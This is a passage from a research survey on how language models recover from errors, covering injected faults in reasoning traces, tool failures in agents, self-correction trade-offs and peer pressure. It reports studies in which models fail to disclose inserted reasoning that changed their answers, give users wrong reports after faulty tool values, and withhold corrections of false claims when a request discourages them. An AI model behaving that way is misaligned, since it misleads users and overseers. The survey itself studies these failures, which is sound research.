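Studies of agents, which act over many steps, measure recovery from mistakes separately from avoidance by starting every model from the same mistake. Several use distillation, in which a student model learns from a stronger teacher, instead of reinforcement learning. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy* (2026), versions of Qwen3-14B resumed from 100 faulty histories in each of three sets of tasks. Two versions that had relied more on the teacher did better than a self-taught version when starting a task from scratch, but about the same when resuming from a mistake. The version that recovered best was trained on the student's mistakes with the teacher's corrections.

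*PivotOPD* (2026) found a closer connection. It replayed 72 decisive mistakes eight times for each model. The untrained model recovered in 8.3% of replays, a model trained only to prevent such mistakes in 45.8%, and one trained in both prevention and recovery in 72.7%. Learning to avoid errors can evidently help a great deal with recovery, but practicing recovery directly improves it further.

Training a student model on its own errors doesn't help if the teacher model merely continues them. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes distillation in which the teacher predicts each next token of the student's text. Once that text contains a wrong step, the teacher's predictions follow from the error and may reinforce it. During training, the student matched the teacher more closely, but its accuracy on new problems fell. A reward for the final answer avoids this problem because it doesn't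 depend on how well the continuation fits the mistake.

### Transfer to other people's faulty arguments

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2 9B with SCoRe to test whether practice on a model's own errors also helps with faulty reasoning from others. Each model answered 327 questions, read an argument against its answer from each of 17 challengers, and answered again. The challengers were sometimes right.

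They divided the results by whether the model's first answer and the challenger's answer were right. If $\pi_m$ is the share of cases in situation $m$ and $r_m$ is how often the model ends with the right answer there, the change in final accuracy is

$$\Delta a = \sum_m \Delta\pi_m\, r_m^{\text{before}} + \sum_m \pi_m^{\text{after}}\, \Delta r_m$$

The first sum is the gain from meeting easier situations, mainly through better first answers. The second is the gain from handling the same situations better. For SCoRe, the first was 0.9 points on Qwen and 1.8 on Gemma, and the second was −1.3 on Qwen and 0.2 on Gemma. Training the models to correct their own answers hadn't helped them deal with other people's arguments.

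Abbasloo and Cheng then trained the models on such disagreements. Each model answered, argued against its own answer in a separate context even if the answer seemed right, judged the argument and answered again. It earned rewards for right answers and correct judgements. The gain from better handling was now 11.1 points on Qwen and 14.8 on Gemma, although the models had practised only on arguments they wrote themselves. Training Qwen on arguments from a larger model worked no better.

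Training also made the models less likely to change their answers when challenged. Qwen kept a right answer against a wrong challenge 88.9% of the time, up from 53.3%, but accepted a right challenge 53.3% of the time, down from 84.1%. To check that this wasn't all the models had learned, Abbasloo and Cheng gave the trained and untrained models identical first answers and challenges. The average of the two rates was still 5.1 points higher after training for Qwen and 17.2 points higher for Gemma.

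## How reasoning models respond to injected errors

Models that learned to revise their work through reinforcement learning practised mostly on their own errors. If checking is one skill, they should also withstand errors that someone else puts into their traces. Tsui found that reasoning models have little or no blind spot, which suggests that they do, but other injection studies report results ranging from nearly complete recovery to collapse.

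### Opposite results from the same models

Von Recum and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models. They cut each model's own correct traces at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, altered the text before the cut, and had the model continue eight times. They counted a problem as recovered if at least five of the eight answers were right. On 600 mathematics problems that all nine models could solve, most models recovered almost every time, and the results were similar in science and logic. QwQ-32B and EXAONE Deep 32B had recovery rates above 99% even after five faulty steps, each followed by some of the model's own reasoning.

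By contrast, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* that starting a model's reasoning trace with an unhelpful passage could reduce its accuracy by as much as 92% of the original value. They tested four kinds of passage: rambling with no content, reasoning about an unrelated question, reasoning about a slightly changed version of the question, and a wrong solution to the right question. Their main models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's traces. Without an injected passage, each averaged more than 70% accuracy over five sets of problems.

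EXAONE Deep 32B and several of the R1-trained models appear in both studies, so most of the disagreement must come from the tests. Two other studies help explain it. Li and Goyal inserted passages about a different question at several points in the trace. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, altered single steps in tasks of varying difficulty.

| Study | Inserted text | Position | Problems | Result |
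|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Recum and colleagues | Usually one altered step | 10% to 90% of the way through | All nine models could solve them | Near-perfect recovery in most models |
| Li and Goyal | A fifth of a trace about another question | 0% to 80% of the way through | All 15 models solved them eight times out of eight | 74.9% average recovery in mathematics, 59.1% in coding |
| Yang and colleagues | Up to a whole trace | At the start | Included problems the model couldn't solve | Accuracy down by as much as 92% |
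| Jia and Mu | One altered step | 25%, 50% or 75% of the way through | The tested model had solved them | Wrong answers after 2.7% to 65.5% of alterations, depending on model and task |

### Length and position

When a single faulty step is injected, the model still has most of its own reasoning to work with. With Yang and colleagues' longest injected passages, it had none, and the injected wrong solutions continued to a final answer. Von Recum and colleagues object that this setup resembles an attack through the prompt, because the tested model wrote none of the trace.

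Li and Goyal found that inserting a distraction at the start of a trace did much more harm than inserting it 20% of the way through. This surprised them, because models usually begin by restating the question and do little work on it. When they kept the first paragraph of each original trace and inserted the distraction after it, average recovery rose above 83.5% for 13 of the 15 models. The restatement adds no information, but it seems to give the model something to return to. Yang and colleagues' inserted passages replaced the restatement, while most of the cuts in von Recum and colleagues' experiment came well after it.

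Errors inserted later do less harm in the other studies too. In Jia and Mu's main experiment, an altered step led to a wrong answer 33.5% of the time when it came a quarter of the way through, 27.4% at the midpoint and 22.5% at three-quarters. This is partly because a late error has fewer steps left to affect.

The pattern is reversed for a model's own errors. In *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026), researchers took Qwen3-4B's failed attempts at competition problems, cut each trace at ten points, and had the model continue 16 times from each point. In the traces shown in the paper, the success rate was high from the early cuts, then dropped sharply and stayed low.

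The model does better when more of the reasoning it has to build on is correct. Cutting a failed trace late keeps more of the faulty reasoning, while inserting an error late in a correct trace keeps more of the sound reasoning. Both cases can therefore be explained without assuming two different skills.

Late alterations to a reasoning trace usually do little harm, but altering the end can be an exception. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) found that changing the end can make reasoning models disregard correct steps and adopt a result those steps don't support. They used only six word problems and a small set of sums, so their experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often.

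### Irrelevant text and plausible errors

Von Recum and colleagues found that injected faulty steps, false mathematical statements, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia did similar amounts of harm. It is surprising that plausible errors did not do more, because a model can dismiss an irrelevant passage by comparing it with the question but may have to redo the work to reject a plausible false step.

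Having another model paraphrase the whole trace up to the cut was meant to be harmless, but it lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the insertions. The paraphrases kept the content but removed many expressions of doubt. Such expressions normally made up about 15% of sentences, but only about 8% of the sentences the models wrote after a paraphrase. An early paraphrase also shortened the traces of four of five models by about 60%. This suggests that recovery depends partly on a writing style the model picks up from its own earlier text, although the paraphrase also changed far more of the trace than the other alterations did.

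Across studies, plausible errors appear more harmful than irrelevant passages. Qwen3-8B recovered from 85.9% of Li and Goyal's irrelevant passages in mathematics, but in the GASP study it initially recovered from only 14.7% of the errors GPT-5 planted. A tight limit on answer length may have contributed to the lower rate. Both tests used problems the model reliably solved.

None of these studies searched for the most harmful text, so even the high scores are averages rather than worst cases.

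### The difficulty of the problem

Jia and Mu altered steps in correct solutions from two ordinary chat models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and a reasoning model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The table gives the percentage of alterations that led to a wrong answer, with the model's undisturbed accuracy in brackets:

| Model | Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | Knowledge questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) |
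|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.9 (86.5) | 22.3 (74.8) | 40.9 (57.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 (55.3) | 62.8 (40.8) | 65.5 (40.1) |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 5.1 (38.5) | 2.7 (52.4) | 16.8 (20.2) |

The kind of alteration differed between tasks, so Jia and Mu also made the same changes to numbers in easy and hard arithmetic. Gemma's rate of wrong answers was 3.9% on GSM8K and 64.5% on long chains of calculation. Adding one to a number did about as much harm as doubling it.

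Some of the wrong-answer rates for hard reasoning tasks are too high because the scoring program marked some right answers as wrong. When two people checked a random sample by hand, the rate on those tasks was 24% instead of the original 44%. It was 15% on knowledge questions and zero on GSM8K, so difficulty still mattered, but less than in the table.

These results support an assumption behind the selection argument, that models tend to miss errors on the same steps they tend to get wrong. Gemma makes most of its own errors on the tasks where altered steps do the most harm. If the three kinds of task were equally common, the average rate of wrong answers after an alteration would be 22.4%. Weighting each task by how often Gemma fails it gives

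$$\frac{13.5 \times 3.9 + 25.2 \times 22.3 + 42.1 \times 40.9}{13.5 + 25.2 + 42.1} \approx 28.9\%$$

The gap would probably be wider with individual steps, since difficulty also varies a great deal within each task.

Jia and Mu attribute the reasoning model's low rates to reinforcement learning. But R1-Distill-Qwen-7B learned by imitating R1's traces, so reinforcement learning could only have helped indirectly. Jia and Mu also altered the solution the model writes after its reasoning, not the reasoning itself. If the intact reasoning was still in the context, the model could have copied the right value from it.

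Difficulty also affects what can be concluded from testing models only on problems they solve without distraction. Li and Goyal's average of 74.9% comes from problems that all 15 models solved every time, including models with only 1.5 billion parameters. They also tested each model on a selection of problems that it had solved at least once, and the average there was about 54%. Some of the extra failures would have happened without any distraction, because a model that has solved a problem once may not solve it every time.

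Von Recum and colleagues' main score, the share of problems on which a model gets at least five of eight answers right, makes recovery look better than a simple average would. A model with a 75% chance of recovering on each attempt would score 89%, and one with a 90% chance would score 99.5%.

Models do much worse when they continue from their own wrong ideas. *SteadyThought* (2026) collected cases where a model's first approach to a problem was wrong and had the model continue from there. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B reached the right answer 13.2% of the time and Qwen3-8B 23.5%. They recovered from 60.6% and 85.9% of Li and Goyal's distractions. But Li and Goyal used only problems that the models always solved, so difficulty could again explain the difference.

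### Whether larger models do worse

Von Recum and colleagues found that larger models recovered better, and the smallest, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, did worst. Yang and colleagues found the reverse when they injected short irrelevant passages, each a tenth as long as a full trace. With these passages, their smallest R1-trained model scored 1.3 times as high as their largest, and smaller models also did better in the two other families they tested.

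Li and Goyal's results depend on the family. These are the percentages of problems that models still solved after a distraction:

| Model | Undisturbed mathematics accuracy | Recovery, mathematics | Recovery, coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.1 | 85.9 | 67.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.0 | 71.8 | 46.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 40.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.6 | 73.5 | 54.5 |
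| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 40.7 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 43.0 |

Recovery falls steadily as model size increases in the Qwen3 models but not in the R1-trained ones. AM-Thinking-32B was the most accurate of all 15 models in mathematics when undisturbed, but had the second-worst recovery. However, each model received passages from its own traces, so the distractions differed between models.

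Yang and colleagues read 30 cases in which the 70-billion-parameter model failed after a short irrelevant passage. In 28 of them, the model continued in the style of the passage. A larger model may be better at continuing whatever text it is given. That would hurt its performance when the trace opens with the wrong subject, but matter less when one bad step follows pages of sound work.

Models recovered about as often when continuing another reasoning model's trace as when continuing their own. Von Recum and colleagues had three models continue one another's altered traces. QwQ-32B recovered on 99.3% of problems with its own traces and on at least 97.1% with the others'. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B recovered on 65% to 68%, regardless of which model had written the trace. Silver and colleagues had found that an earlier version of QwQ recovered much less often when the opening came from LLaMA, which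 isn't a reasoning model. All the traces in von Recum and colleagues' study came from reasoning models, so QwQ's recovery may depend more on a familiar style of reasoning than on having written the trace itself.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Two of Li and Goyal's models, DeepScaleR and DeepMath, are versions of R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with further reinforcement learning in mathematics. Their recovery rates in mathematics were 82.4% and 88.0%, compared with 60.6% for the original model. They also recovered much more often than the original model in coding.

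In a controlled experiment, Li and Goyal then trained models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters only on correct traces from AM-Thinking. Both models inherited AM-Thinking's poor recovery, even though their ordinary accuracy was similar to that of models trained on traces from QwQ or Qwen3. Reinforcement learning then improved recovery by 15% to 29%, which closed the gap, but improved ordinary accuracy by only 5% to 8%.

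This is evidence for the one-skill view, because during reinforcement learning the models practised only on their own attempts, without planted distractions, yet became better at recovering from inserted text. Li and Goyal suggest that the models learned what to do when reasoning goes wrong, which correct examples alone can't teach. But the inserted text was irrelevant rather than a wrong step, so a stronger habit of returning to the question would produce the same result even if the models got no better at finding errors.

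Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee good recovery either. AM-Thinking was trained with it after imitation training, and across the 15 models, those trained with reinforcement learning show no consistent advantage.

### Using correct help

A model could resist bad insertions by distrusting everything it didn't write. Li and Goyal's guidability test measures whether models can use good insertions. They chose problems that a model solved at most once in eight attempts, then began the model's trace with part of a stronger model's correct reasoning.

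In mathematics, none of the ten models tested solved more than 9.2% of the problems that all ten found hard. Qwen3-1.7B, which recovered from 98.4% of distractions, solved only 6.1%. Help from the model whose traces it was originally trained on worked no better.

Low scores are partly expected on such hard problems, since a model may be unable to solve them even from a good start. But across each model's own set of hard problems, an average of 18.6% of the inserted openings contained the right answer, and models often rejected it and gave a wrong one. So recovering well from irrelevant text is not evidence that a model can judge whether reasoning is correct. Guidability was higher in coding, where the models solved between 21% and 47% of the shared problems.

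### Noticing a fault and acting on it

Yang and colleagues also showed models each passage separately and asked whether it had a particular flaw, such as answering a different question. The larger models recognised irrelevant passages almost perfectly, yet the same passages badly disrupted their reasoning when placed at the start of the trace. This fits the view that models have a skill they don't always use, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because the models were also asked directly about the flaw. The models had trouble even recognising wrong solutions, and were worse at judging them than at solving the questions from scratch.

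Prompting the models to reconsider helped only partly. A general instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. Adding "But wait, let me think again" after a wrong solution, or after a full trace about the changed question, raised accuracy by 15 to 34 points. Even then, accuracy reached no more than about half its level without the injected text. In 29 of the 30 failures that Yang and colleagues read, the model had already stopped to reconsider at least once, but it had checked details of the irrelevant problem without noticing that it was the wrong one.

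Phan and colleagues found that when R1-trained models recovered from an injected error, they usually did so without explicitly correcting it. They made such corrections for fewer than 6% of the arithmetic errors planted in GSM8K problems. Qwen3-4B recovered within its trace in 42.7% of cases, and in 81.9% on the harder MATH-500 problems.

Reasoning models also struggle to tell when someone has changed their traces. Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, report very modest accuracy, about the same for a model's own traces as for other models'. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), inserted reasoning changed models' answers, but when asked to explain the change, the models failed to mention the most extreme insertions over 90% of the time.

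*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured separately whether tool-using agents noticed errors and whether they acted on them. Six models worked through 24 tasks involving systems such as file storage and travel booking. In most runs, one tool failed once by timing out, disappearing, rejecting a valid input or returning a plausible but wrong value. Another model judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

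Agents noticed 91.3% of the failures that came with an error message, but only 58.8% of the wrong values. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of cases where the tool had worked correctly. The wrong values appeared in a tool's message, not in the model's own turn, so labeling a value as coming from another source doesn't ensure that a model will check it. Kraishan tested asking agents to check every result on one pair of models, and it made no measurable difference.

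Each of the three reasoning models had an ordinary sibling from the same family. These are the differences in percentage points between the reasoning model and its sibling after a fault:

| Family | Noticed the fault | Changed the next action | Ended in the expected state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −6.2 | +4.3 | −1.9 |
| DeepSeek | −4.0 | +8.7 | −3.2 |
| Qwen3 | −16.6 | +17.8 | −2.5 |
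| All pairs | −9.3 | +10.4 | −2.4 |

Reasoning models noticed fewer faults but more often tried something different, and recovery was about the same. Only the Qwen3 pair shows a clear difference in both noticing faults and trying something different. The difference in noticing may also partly be a difference in reporting, because agents that noticed a fault but didn't mention it were counted as having missed it.

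Recovery is hard to measure in this setting because two undisturbed runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. A missing tool was the only fault that clearly reduced recovery below that baseline, to 39.9%. A wrong value seldom changed the final state, but it could make the agent's report to the user wrong.

### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated these trace-injection tests on models released in the second half of 2026. Even Jia and Mu's study, from September 2026, used models from 2024 and early 2025. Most of the newest models are closed, and outside researchers can't edit their reasoning.

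The closest evidence comes from *SecondChance* (Dokme, Avsian and Heck, 2026), which tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol and 11 other models as agents. The errors arose naturally, rather than being planted, as ten open models attempted tasks such as customer service for a phone company. The researchers selected 129 points just after a mistake, such as changing the settings on the wrong phone line, and had other models take over from there. GPT-6.1-sol wasn't one of the ten, so every error it faced was made by another model but appeared in GPT-6.1-sol's own history.

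GPT-6.1-sol ran on 75 of these cases. Without help, it corrected the error in 21% of them and recovered completely in 16%. A complete recovery also required finishing the task and, in the customer-service cases, telling the user about the error. Across all 12 models, the average rate of complete recovery was 2%. Many of the errors may have been impossible to fix. Of the 129, the researchers demonstrated a fix for 57, proved that 15 had none, and couldn't determine whether the rest were fixable.

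Telling models that there had been an error, or even where it was, hardly helped most of them. GPT-6.1-sol corrected 43% and recovered completely in 27% when given a description of the error and guidance on repairing it. Without the repair guidance, it told the customer about the mistake in 74% of runs, while no other model did so in more than 6%. Dokme and colleagues didn't collect errors from GPT-6.1-sol itself, so they have no matching figure for how often it repairs its own.

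## Whether more self-doubt costs correct answers

Most injection tests contain only errors, so a model that objected to everything could do well on them but would keep abandoning right answers in ordinary work. Kim and colleagues' training had a similar drawback, since their model made less use of correct beginnings, but GASP and RECAP suggest that this isn't inevitable.

### Sensitivity and criterion

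The measure $d'$, which Kou and colleagues applied to the word "wait", captures a model's sensitivity. Its criterion is a separate matter: how much evidence of an error it needs before it objects. If $H$ is the share of wrong answers it objects to and $F$ the share of right answers it objects to, then $d'$ is $z(H) - z(F)$, as before, and the criterion is

$$k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A model with a low criterion $k$ objects readily. In the following invented example, only $k$ changes, and $d'$ stays at 1.5. Half of the model's objections to wrong answers lead it to the right answer, and half of its false alarms replace a right answer with a wrong one.

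| $k$ | Wrong answers objected to (%) | Right answers objected to (%) | Change if 50% of first answers are right (points) | Change if 90% are right (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | 93.3 | 50.0 | +10.8 | −17.8 |
| 0 | 77.3 | 22.7 | +13.7 | −6.3 |
| 0.75 | 50.0 | 6.7 | +10.8 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | 22.7 | 1.2 | +5.4 | +0.6 |

On a test containing only errors, the model in the top row would look best, because it repairs 47% of them and the model in the bottom row repairs only 11%. The order reverses for a model that is usually right.

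### The break-even formula

The earlier formula for two attempts also gives the net effect of a review. If $a$ is the accuracy of the first answers, $c$ the share of wrong answers the model corrects (previously $nr$) and $f$ the share of right answers it spoils (previously $s$), accuracy changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a f$$

For example, if $c = 0.30$ and $f = 0.04$, a model that starts at 90% accuracy gains 3 points from corrections and loses 3.6 from spoiled answers, a net loss of 0.6 points. With the same rates, a model that starts at 50% has a net gain of 13 points.

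A review helps only if $c/f$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, points out how quickly this requirement grows, from a ratio of 3 at 75% accuracy to 19 at 95%. Setting $\Delta$ to zero gives the break-even accuracy:

$$a^* = \frac{c}{c+f}$$

In the illustration, $a^*$ is 88%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) derives the same expression, for a single question, as the level that accuracy approaches over repeated reviews. If the rates stayed constant, a model's accuracy would rise or fall towards 88%, depending on where it started. In practice $c$ tends to fall, because errors that survive one review are harder to correct in the next.

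Two models tested in *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) fit the formula closely. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo corrected 33.8% of its wrong answers and spoiled 4.4% of its right ones, while GPT-4 Turbo corrected 23.9% and spoiled 3.2%. Both models break even at an accuracy of about 88%. GPT-3.5 Turbo started below that and rose from 81.3% to 84.0%. GPT-4 Turbo started above it and fell from 93.6% to 92.1%, even though it spoiled a smaller share of its right answers.

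The formula also shows that the most accurate models can spoil very few right solutions before review lowers their accuracy. In Li's experiment, DeepSeek corrected five of its 30 wrong solutions in one review, so spoiling more than five of its 470 right ones, or 1.1%, would have caused a net loss. GPT-3.5 corrected 45 of 168 and could have spoiled up to 13.6% of its right solutions without a net loss.

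Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, connect the formula to sensitivity and criterion. If $r$ is again the chance of repair and $q$ the chance that a false alarm ends in a wrong answer, then $c = Hr$, $f = Fq$ and

$$\Delta = (1-a)Hr - aFq$$

Prompting a model to be more critical normally raises both $H$ and $F$. Whether this helps depends on the model's accuracy and on how much faster $H$ rises than $F$.

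### Asking "Are you sure?"

Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction*, directly measured how often models changed right answers to wrong ones. They gave seven models 3,270 yes-or-no questions and followed every answer, right or wrong, with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." Accuracy fell for all seven. The table covers four of them. Its last two columns are calculated from the others, which is possible because changing a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question makes it right.

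| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Right answers overturned (%) | Wrong answers corrected (%) | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 83.6 | 78.7 | 13.2 | 37 | 0.80 |
| GPT-4o | 84.1 | 79.2 | 11.3 | 29 | 0.66 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 74.6 | 62.5 | 34.0 | 52 | 0.47 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 49.2 | 58.8 | 68 | 0.23 |

Llama corrected the largest share of its wrong answers, so it would have ranked first on a test containing only wrong answers. But it changed right answers almost as often, which is little better than changing answers at random.

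Asking "Are you sure?" may itself have lowered the threshold for doubting an answer. In Llama 3 8B, the internal preference for the right answer changed similarly across layers after "Are you sure?" and after "You are wrong," so the model apparently treated a neutral question much like a denial.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the models on four to ten examples in which a right answer stayed the same after the question. Afterwards, none of the three overturned any right answers. For Llama and GPT-3.5 Turbo, this was mostly because they stopped changing their answers. Judging by their accuracy, they now corrected only about 2% and 6% of their wrong answers, respectively. GPT-4o still corrected about 25%, close to its original rate, so its sensitivity seems to have improved as well. So few examples are very unlikely to have taught it new facts.

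Revision can also break code that doesn't need fixing. In the reverse of an injection test, Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 Python programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them, and 100 when the request also included material written by another model.

### Prompts change the criterion, training can change sensitivity

Yang and colleagues' experiments give the clearest evidence of a criterion shift. They had Llama 3 8B review its answers under three prompts: one that just repeated the question, one that encouraged confidence in right answers, and one that told it to look for errors. On average across three sets of questions, the critical prompt raised the share of wrong answers corrected from 29.3% to 48.7% but lowered the share of right answers kept from 90.9% to 67.8%. The confidence prompt had the opposite effect on both.

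One of the three sets consisted of yes-or-no questions, which makes it possible to calculate $d'$. The model's accuracy before review was 62.3%.

| Prompt | Wrong answers changed (%) | Right answers changed (%) | $d'$ | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | 29.8 | 14.0 | 0.55 | 64.8 |
| Encourage confidence | 8.9 | 3.9 | 0.42 | 63.2 |
| Look for errors | 62.3 | 45.4 | 0.43 | 57.5 |

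The critical prompt made the model change seven times as many wrong answers as the confidence prompt did, while $d'$ stayed nearly the same. The model became more likely to change its answers but no better at telling which ones were wrong.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on examples that paired a question with a first answer. When the first answers were all right and the model was trained to keep them, it changed about 1% of both its right and its wrong answers to the yes-or-no questions. When they were all wrong and it was trained to correct them, it changed about 99% of both. Sensitivity ($d'$) was close to zero in each case. Training on both kinds of example gave a $d'$ of 1.18, compared with 0.52 after ordinary fine-tuning, and having the model review its answers then raised accuracy from 62.4% to 74.0%.

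Training only on planted errors carries the same risk as training only on wrong answers. The benefit of the mixture was less clear on other tasks, though. On GSM8K, it mainly helped the model keep right answers. On general knowledge, the model corrected fewer wrong answers after training on the mixture than after ordinary fine-tuning.

A high correction rate is a poor measure of success by itself. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some methods with high self-correction rates ended up less accurate than methods that corrected less often.

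### Tasks where checking is easy

The trade-off is much milder when a model can check an answer reliably. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models on several tasks, including finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. Such values may be hard to find, but they are easy to check by substituting them into the formula. On this task, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite corrected 57% of its wrong answers and changed under 1% of its right answers to wrong ones. On multiple-choice questions from a hard reasoning benchmark, the same model corrected 27% of its wrong answers and changed 23% of its right answers to wrong ones.

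Gemini 3 Pro Preview improved from 97% to 100% on the logical formulas after reviewing its answers. At 97% accuracy, a model gains from a review only if it corrects wrong answers at more than 32 times the rate at which it spoils right ones, and Gemini spoiled none. High accuracy makes a review riskier, but a model can still gain from one if it is good enough at telling its wrong answers from its right ones.

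By contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 revised too readily in Codenames, a game in which a player gives a one-word clue to lead a partner to several target words. It replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. With such a low threshold for changing an answer, the review just replaces the first attempt with the second.

In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, self-correction by five models without a reasoning mode improved 233 answers and worsened 342. The loss was 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. The formula predicts a larger loss when starting accuracy is higher, because there are more right answers to spoil. In 69.6% of the spoiled cases, the model had found a fault that wasn't there.

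### Corrections that only repair the format

Some of these changes occur without the model revising its answer. A scoring program usually marks a response wrong if it can't find an answer in it. The program therefore records a correction when the model runs out of space on its first attempt and states the correct answer on its second. It also counts a correct first answer as spoiled if the review runs too long to state one.

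Chen and colleagues separated such cases from those in which the program could read both answers, across 29 combinations of model and task. In the 12 combinations where the program often failed to find an answer, format had a larger effect than changed answers did. Changing the prompts turned an apparent loss from self-correction into an apparent gain on the same problems.

They repeated the test with two much larger models, Tencent's Hy3 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, in five combinations. Measured accuracy rose by up to 27.5 points, but there was no net change in cases where the scoring program could read both answers. Models with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters did change their answers, often for the worse. Estimates of $c$ and $f$ are therefore reliable only if researchers have checked that the program could read both answers.

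### Checks that find nothing

A check can also be wasteful without introducing an error. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 classify the steps in four reasoning models' solutions to mathematics problems. Around a third of the steps were reflections on the model's own reasoning. In Qwen3-8B, between 40% and 58% of those reflections rechecked an earlier result, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed it. All four models reflected more on an easier set of problems than on harder competition problems, so their checks weren't limited to the steps most likely to be wrong.

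In these confirmations, the model checked a step and kept it, so they aren't false alarms. They use extra computation but don't lose right answers. The remaining 5% to 15% found a real mistake, which could matter a great deal in a long trace with many checks.

Long and colleagues tried to skip only the checks that were unlikely to find an error. They collected a model's earlier rechecks and recorded which had led to a correction. When the model began a new recheck, their program looked up similar ones, and if those had rarely found an error, it inserted a short message telling the model to move on. This cut token use by up to 20.3% with about the same accuracy. Unlike a uniform instruction to check more or less, the program in effect set a different criterion for each kind of step, based on where errors had occurred before.

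### Resisting peers who are wrong

An agent that works with other models has to decide whether to give up its answer when they disagree. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu (2026) had models answer multiple-choice questions and then told them how many peers had chosen a different option, without giving any arguments from those peers. A revision was harmful if the model gave up a right answer. Hu argues that blocking only the harmful revisions requires knowing which of the original answers were right.

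This ties resistance to an injected wrong answer directly to how well the model knows whether its own answer is right. Across six model families, the best available signals predicted whether the original answer was right with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.89. If the scores for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal variance, this corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.5 to 1.7. Larger models weren't consistently better. In one comparison, the AUROC was 0.78 at 7 billion parameters and 0.81 at 72 billion.

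A filter based on confidence could block about 95% of harmful revisions, but it would also block most of the helpful ones. Hu also steered the models along an internal direction that represented correctness. Within the practical range, this changed how readily they revised their answers, but not how well they told right answers from wrong ones. The rates of harmful and helpful revision rose and fell together, with a gap of less than 5 points in models of up to 8 billion parameters.

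The consequences can be worse in groups. When most of the models started with the wrong answer, discussion usually led the group to agree on it, and adding more models didn't help. In a simple simulation, a filter needed an AUROC of about 0.96 to prevent this, higher than any Hu measured.

Models could still do better when a peer gives reasons or evidence, because that new information may help them judge their first answers more accurately. Even the mix of opinions made a difference, since models gave up right answers about 2.2 times as often when the peers all agreed on a wrong one as when the peers were divided.

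### Corrections withheld from users

Models can also object too little. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, study what they call factual strictness, a model's willingness to correct a false claim when the context discourages it. They presented 300 false claims to eight models, first alone and then inside routine requests, such as writing a document based on the claim. These requests also discouraged unsolicited comments.

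GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they were presented alone and 10.0% when they were inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 99.0% to 68.3%. Each of the eight models lost between 19% and 90% of the corrections it had made in isolation. The researchers tried up to ten versions of the request per claim, and the median number needed to suppress a correction was between one and four. A single request would therefore probably suppress fewer corrections.

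They conclude that the models register the error but don't act on it. In Qwen3.5-9B, the hidden states at the false claim were almost identical in both settings, and the claims to which the model assigned the lowest probability in one setting also got the lowest in the other. This shows that the task didn't stop the model from processing the claim, but a model can assign a claim low probability without recognising that it is false. The behavioural result is stronger evidence that the model could recognise the error, because it had corrected the same claim when it stood alone.

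Since the models could recognise these errors, better sensitivity wouldn't help much. The request had raised their criterion for speaking up, partly because it asked for that. Steering Qwen3.5-9B towards correction increased its correction rate from zero to 58.2%. But all the claims were false, so the experiment doesn't show how often the steered model would also "correct" true ones.

### What better sensitivity would change

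The invented example at the start of this section shows how much of the conflict is due to weak sensitivity. With equal chances of repair and damage ($r = q$), the best criterion is

$$k_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

A model that is right half the time should use a criterion of $k = 0$. At 90% accuracy and a $d'$ of 1.5, the best criterion is about 1.5, and using 0 instead turns a gain of 0.6 points into a loss of 6.3. If $d'$ doubles to 3, the best criterion falls to 0.7 and the gain rises to 3.3 points. Even $k = 0$ would then gain 1.7 points, so the model could be as ready to object in ordinary work as in a context full of errors without a net loss of correct answers.

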